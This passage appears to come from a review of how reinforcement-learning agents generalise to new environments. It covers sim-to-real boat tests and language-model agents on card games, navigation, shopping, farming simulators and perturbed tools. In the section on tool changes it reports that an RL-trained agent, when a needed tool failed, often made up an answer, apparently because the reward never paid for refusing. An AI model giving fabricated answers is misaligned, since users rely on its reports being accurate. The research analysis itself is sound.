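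The experiment covered 15 target positions under each of 14 conditions, giving 210 simulated runs and 210 matching real ones. A program, rather than the camera, supplied the target positions so that errors in detecting waste would not affect the comparison. A run succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach. The table gives some of the results, with energy measured as total thruster effort per metre of distance to the target.

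| Condition | Success, Gazebo | Success, boat | Energy, Gazebo | Energy, boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Off-centre load | 100% | 100% | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 100% | 93% | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Policy trained without the thruster delay | 93% | 73% | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Same policy, with late position data | 67% | 60% | 60.4 | 64.0 |

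The thruster delay caused the most trouble. A chip on the boat limits how quickly the thruster commands can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. Batista and colleagues discovered this by measuring the signals sent to the motors. For the last two rows, they deliberately trained a policy in a simulator without the limit. With that policy, the real boat swung from side to side, used about twice as much energy and missed four of the 15 targets.

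Gazebo included the limit, so this policy also did badly there. It turned about 2.2 radians more than necessary both in Gazebo and on the real boat, compared with about 0.2 for the normal policy. The sim-to-real gap in turning was therefore only 0.07 radians. That gap measures how well Gazebo predicts the boat's behavior. The harm done by the faulty training simulator shows up when the two policies are compared on the boat, where the normal policy had a success rate of 100% and this one had 73%.

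Batista and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as an average of absolute differences:

gap = (1/n) · Σ |simulated result − real result|

However, their published gaps are differences between the average results for each condition, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the boat misses one target by 20 cm in simulation but hits it in reality, and does the reverse with another target, the average miss is the same in both and the gap is zero.

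It is also hard to create the same disturbance in both environments. To represent the off-centre load, the researchers added 6.25 kg to the simulated boat, moved its centre of gravity and raised one of its drag coefficients by half. On the real boat, they attached a 5.2 kg weight to one side. Energy use rose by 9% in Gazebo and by 25% on the real boat. Part of that difference may come from how they represented the load, and part from errors in Gazebo's model of the water.

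All the normal tests used one policy from one training run, although four other runs had given similar results in training. Each condition had 15 targets, so one target changes the success rate by 6.7 percentage points.

Finally, Batista and colleagues had the boat find plastic bottles with its own camera. Over five outings, it collected 35 of 40 bottles without help. The other five drifted out of the search area, and an operator had to steer the boat to them. The researchers attribute these misses mainly to the simple rule for choosing the next target, which kept no record of bottles once they left the camera's view.

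## Language model agents moved to new environments

A language model can act as an agent if a program carries out the commands it writes and returns the results as text. The model also reads the rules and permitted actions as text, so it can run in a test environment whose observations and actions differ from those in training. By contrast, a robot controller with six outputs can't control a robot with eight motors.

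### One episode in text

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 search and calculation tools. In one episode, a user gives a phone number and asks where the place is. No tool converts a phone number into a location, so the agent uses one tool to find the place's name, then passes the name to a second tool to get the coordinates, which it gives as its answer.

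Here an observation is the text a tool returns, and the dynamics are the rules that determine a tool's result for a given call. An action is a whole message, including any written reasoning, although researchers also describe each token as an action. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat all earlier actions and observations as the state, because the model takes them as input for every action.

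The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the task. Researchers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples until the model succeeds at least sometimes.

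### New card values and new direction words

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and changed one rule in each at test. In the card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 at test, and the prompt states the values. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets, answering with compass directions in training and with words such as "left" and "slightly right" at test.

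Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and used equal computation. These are the results under the new rules:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
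| Navigation, from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card results are the percentage of games solved, while the navigation results are the percentage of individual steps that were correct. If errors are independent, an agent with 91.8% per-step accuracy would complete about 42% of ten-step routes without an error, and one with 80.8% would complete about 12%.

Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance under every new rule, and supervised fine-tuning always reduced it. But even after reinforcement learning, the model failed 85% of the card games described in text. Much of the improvement depended on letting the model revise its answers after a checking program pointed out mistakes. In a separate test of the card game, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts per game and by 0.5 points with one.

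Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of the failure of supervised fine-tuning to training prompts that never varied. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one Sokoban test, the prompt told a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model to answer with numbers instead of words like "up" or "left", and the model scored 0%. When the researchers kept that prompt but accepted the original words as answers, the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new instruction, much as the CoinRun agents ignored the moved coin.

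Lin and colleagues then varied the action words and card values during training. They also tried adding written reasoning to the examples. These are the success rates for the Qwen model:

| Training | Sokoban, original words | Sokoban, letters for moves | Cards, original values | Cards, values 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 61% | 6% |
| Supervised, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 78% | 7% |
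| Supervised, varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 97% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 93% | 80% |

Varied prompts were enough for the model to handle the new words in Sokoban, but for the card values that Chu and colleagues had tested, it also needed examples with reasoning. Those examples came from another model that the researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task, so the result is only partial evidence for supervised training, but it does show that the data can matter more than the method. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* supports this with its finding that supervised training generalised much better when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning did.

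### Easy and hard tasks in one environment

Xi and colleagues studied larger changes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments:

- In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product in a simulated online shop.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft.
- In ALFWorld, it does household tasks such as finding and moving objects.
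- In BabyAI, it follows instructions in a grid world.

They first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks, averaged over eight attempts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Trained on easy, then hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
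| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 77.5 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 |

Most of what the model learned on easy tasks carried over to hard ones. On average, it scored only about 5 points lower on hard tasks than a model trained on them. However, difficulty was defined relative to one untrained model, and ALFWorld's hard tasks were no longer hard after training.

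### Five environments, one training environment at a time

The results were very different when Xi and colleagues trained the model in one environment and tested it in the other four. The text, the commands, the dynamics and the reward could then all change together. These are the scores of the 7B model:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
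| Untrained | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

In the environment used for training, the score rose by an average of 41 points for the 7B model and 51 for the 3B model. In the other environments, it rose by an average of 3.44 points for the 7B model and 3.32 for the 3B model.

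The individual results behind these small averages vary widely. On WebShop, the 7B model gained 18.48 points after training in SearchQA and lost 18.34 after training in BabyAI. More than half of the total gain in new environments came from tests in BabyAI. Without those tests, the 7B model's average gain would be about 1.7 points.

Xi and colleagues attribute the gain from training on SearchQA to better searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. In their view, the fall from 28.59 to 10.25 happened because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. The agent came to depend on the list and then chose invalid actions in WebShop, which doesn't provide one.

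That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the 3B model trained on the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model's drop doesn't appear to be a chance result from one run, because a 7B model trained first in TextCraft and then in BabyAI scored 23.0 on WebShop, compared with 38.30 after TextCraft alone.

Training in a second environment usually did little harm to performance in the first. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the 7B model scored 86.32 on WebShop, almost the same as before it trained on TextCraft.

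### Gain over the untrained model and loss after the move

Instead of the generalisation gap, studies of language models often report the gain over the untrained model:

gain = trained model's score in the new environment − untrained model's score there

It is also possible to compare the model with one trained in the new environment:

shortfall = score of a model trained there − score of the transferred model

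The table compares both with the generalisation gap, using results from Xi and colleagues.

| | WebShop to SearchQA | SearchQA to BabyAI | BabyAI to WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in training environment | 86.50 | 46.12 | 88.79 |
| Score in new environment | 33.28 | 80.33 | 10.25 |
| Generalisation gap | 53.22 | −34.21 | 78.54 |
| Gain over untrained model | 2.09 | 13.33 | −18.34 |
| Shortfall | 12.84 | 8.46 | 76.25 |

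The generalisation gap is almost useless here because the environments differ in difficulty. The model trained in SearchQA has a negative gap in BabyAI only because BabyAI is easier. The gain measures whether the training helped in the new environment, and the shortfall measures how much more the model could have learned by training there.

A model moved to a new environment can achieve much of the score of a model trained there and still do worse than an untrained model. Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to manage crops in three simulators. On their scale, doing nothing scores 0 and following a fixed set of farming rules scores 1. In the simulator WOFOST, a model trained there scored 2.99, while one trained in another simulator, DSSAT, scored 2.13, or 71% as much. But the untrained model scored 2.33, so training in DSSAT had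 made the model worse in WOFOST. Four of the six transfers between simulators scored below the untrained model.

The other two transfers, both into DSSAT, scored 0.45 and 0.31, compared with 0 for the untrained model. These gains can be misleading because the untrained model had put every answer in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to write answers that the program could read.

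Gui and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time. Renaming the observed quantities did little harm, and the scores stayed between 4.4 and 5.4 under seven versions of the observations. When they removed the quantities that indicate whether the crop needs water or fertiliser, the score dropped to 0.94. The number of changed fields would be a poor measure of this shift, because removing a few quantities lowered the score far more than renaming all of them.

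### Changes to tools and their replies

Lv and colleagues graded many small changes in the setting they call OpenAgent. In an environment of Beijing places, they altered the user's questions, the tools, the observations or the whole subject area. For example, they made questions vague, replaced tool names with random codes, and returned results as plain text instead of a structured record. To test a new subject area, they had the agent register patients at a hospital instead of looking up addresses, using a similar sequence of steps.

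They count every change to the tools as a shift in the action space, but these changes affect different parts of the interaction. A new tool name changes what the agent has to write. In another test, a price tool multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The same call then has a different result, which is a change in the dynamics by the definitions used for other environments.

The tests form four tiers, which Lv and colleagues order from shallow to deep: perception, interaction, reasoning and internalisation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table gives results for one difficult test from each tier. The first three rows show the change in accuracy from the unchanged environment, in percentage points. The last row shows how often the model correctly refused to answer.

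| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Supervised with disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the description of a familiar tool forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Tier 2: a tool's reply names a replacement tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Tier 3: the tools have to run in reverse order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Tier 4: a necessary tool fails and has no substitute | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

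The supervised model lost the most accuracy in tier 1 and the least in tier 3, even though tier 3 is supposed to be deeper. The tiers therefore don't measure how intense a shift is.

The agent trained with reinforcement learning generally lost less performance. It was more likely to read the tool descriptions and to switch tools when a reply included an instruction to do so. But it also lost much of its accuracy when the tools had to run in reverse order. When a necessary tool failed, it often acknowledged the failure but still made up an answer.

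The reward probably explains this last result. A correct answer was worth 0.8 and a correct format 0.2, and every training question had an answer, so the agent never earned anything by refusing. The supervised model's training had the same gap. Mixing in disturbed examples, some of which ended in a refusal, raised its refusal rate from 0.2% to 99.6%. These examples make the training data more like the test, so the increase is evidence about the value of broader training data, not about how well the model copes with unfamiliar kinds of failure.

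### Text length and episode length as proxies

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for properties of the training environment that predict how well a model does in other environments. No study in this section computes the kind of environment distance used for mazes and robot arms. The states of an online shop, for example, would be hard to match with those of a kitchen.

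They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. They measured how much information a state contains by the average number of characters per state, and how much planning a task needs by the average number of steps per episode. The last two columns show changes in success rate from the starting checkpoint, in percentage points.

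| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per episode | Change in training environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

In Liu and colleagues' study, all 12 transfers lowered the score, by an average of 4.4 points, whereas Xi and colleagues found small average gains. The two studies used different models and environments, and Liu and colleagues had already partly trained their model before they measured its starting score. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce an average gain of 3 points in new environments, even for models of about this size.

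Liu and colleagues conclude that long states and long plans help preserve performance in other environments. Four environments are very few to support this conclusion. ALFWorld has the shortest states and the largest performance loss, but SciWorld, which has the shortest states of the other three, has the smallest loss.

Both proxies also depend on choices that have little to do with the task. Liu and colleagues described the Sokoban board by listing the coordinates of every wall and object, because the model failed to learn from a grid of symbols. The grid would have described the same puzzle in far fewer characters. For the step count, every failed episode is recorded as 50 steps, so a three-step task that the model always fails would appear to need more planning than a 40-step task that it always solves.

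Liu and colleagues' experiment with added text is better evidence. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant remarks to the states, such as a mention that the wall is blue. The combined score in the other environments rose for all three training environments they tried. The increases, calculated from the published scores, were 20% to 30% from one starting checkpoint and 6% to 33% from another. (Liu and colleagues report higher percentages for the first checkpoint than their own scores and formula give.) From the second checkpoint, eight of the nine scores were still lower than before reinforcement learning, so the added text mostly made the drop smaller.

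The length of the text may not have caused the improvement. The remarks also made the states more varied and taught the model to ignore irrelevant details, as random backgrounds do for agents that learn from images.

*CrossEnv* (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that combine several environments. The models improved on new combinations of familiar environments, but the gains were not consistently larger on tasks more similar to the training data.

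### What the model had already seen

An environment that is new in reinforcement learning may already be familiar to a language model from pretraining, when the model learns from enormous collections of text. These collections may include descriptions, code or even solutions for public benchmarks. All five environments used by Xi and colleagues come from work published between 2017 and 2023, before Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024. The new card values in the test by Chu and colleagues also match the common practice of numbering a deck from 1 to 13.

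Subtracting the untrained model's score, such as its 67% on BabyAI, accounts for what the model could already do, but not for knowledge it had and couldn't yet use, perhaps because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. If training in one environment fixes the format, the score in another may rise even though the model has learned nothing new about the task.

Liu and colleagues partly tested how earlier data affects transfer by comparing two starting checkpoints. Before reinforcement learning, the second had supervised training on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. After both trained by reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the first checkpoint's success on WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the second's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. When both trained in WebShop instead, the first checkpoint's success on Sokoban barely changed (12.5% to 12.8%), while the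 second's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%.

Each comparison used the same reinforcement learning and the same tests, so the difference came from the earlier training. A similar effect from pretraining would be hard to detect, because developers rarely publish all their training data. Lv and colleagues replaced the names and phone numbers in their database with random ones, which prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the model can still benefit from having seen other tools and addresses in pretraining.

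### A model with 122 billion parameters

Most of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 11 billion parameters. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a much larger one, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion at a time. Its 363 training tasks involved office documents, calendars, files and web browsing, but no software engineering. The researchers first fine-tuned it on successful examples from another model, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

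| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the training collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

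The average gain on the five outside benchmarks was 5.4 points, about a third of the gain on new tasks from the training collection. The largest of the five gains was on Toolathlon, which shares some tools with the training tasks. Software repair also improved, even though the training tasks included none. The trained model checked its work more often, running formal tests in 73.3% of the repair tasks, up from 37.5% before training.

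This was a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues didn't measure how much of the result came from supervised fine-tuning and how much from reinforcement learning. They also couldn't inspect the pretraining data. Longer training on the same tasks eventually made performance worse, which they think was due to overfitting.

The result makes it unlikely that weak or negative transfer is inevitable, but it doesn't show that larger models transfer better, because the training tasks, methods and benchmarks all differed from those in the smaller studies. Xi and colleagues trained two model sizes on the same tasks, and the larger model's average gain in new environments was only 0.12 points higher.
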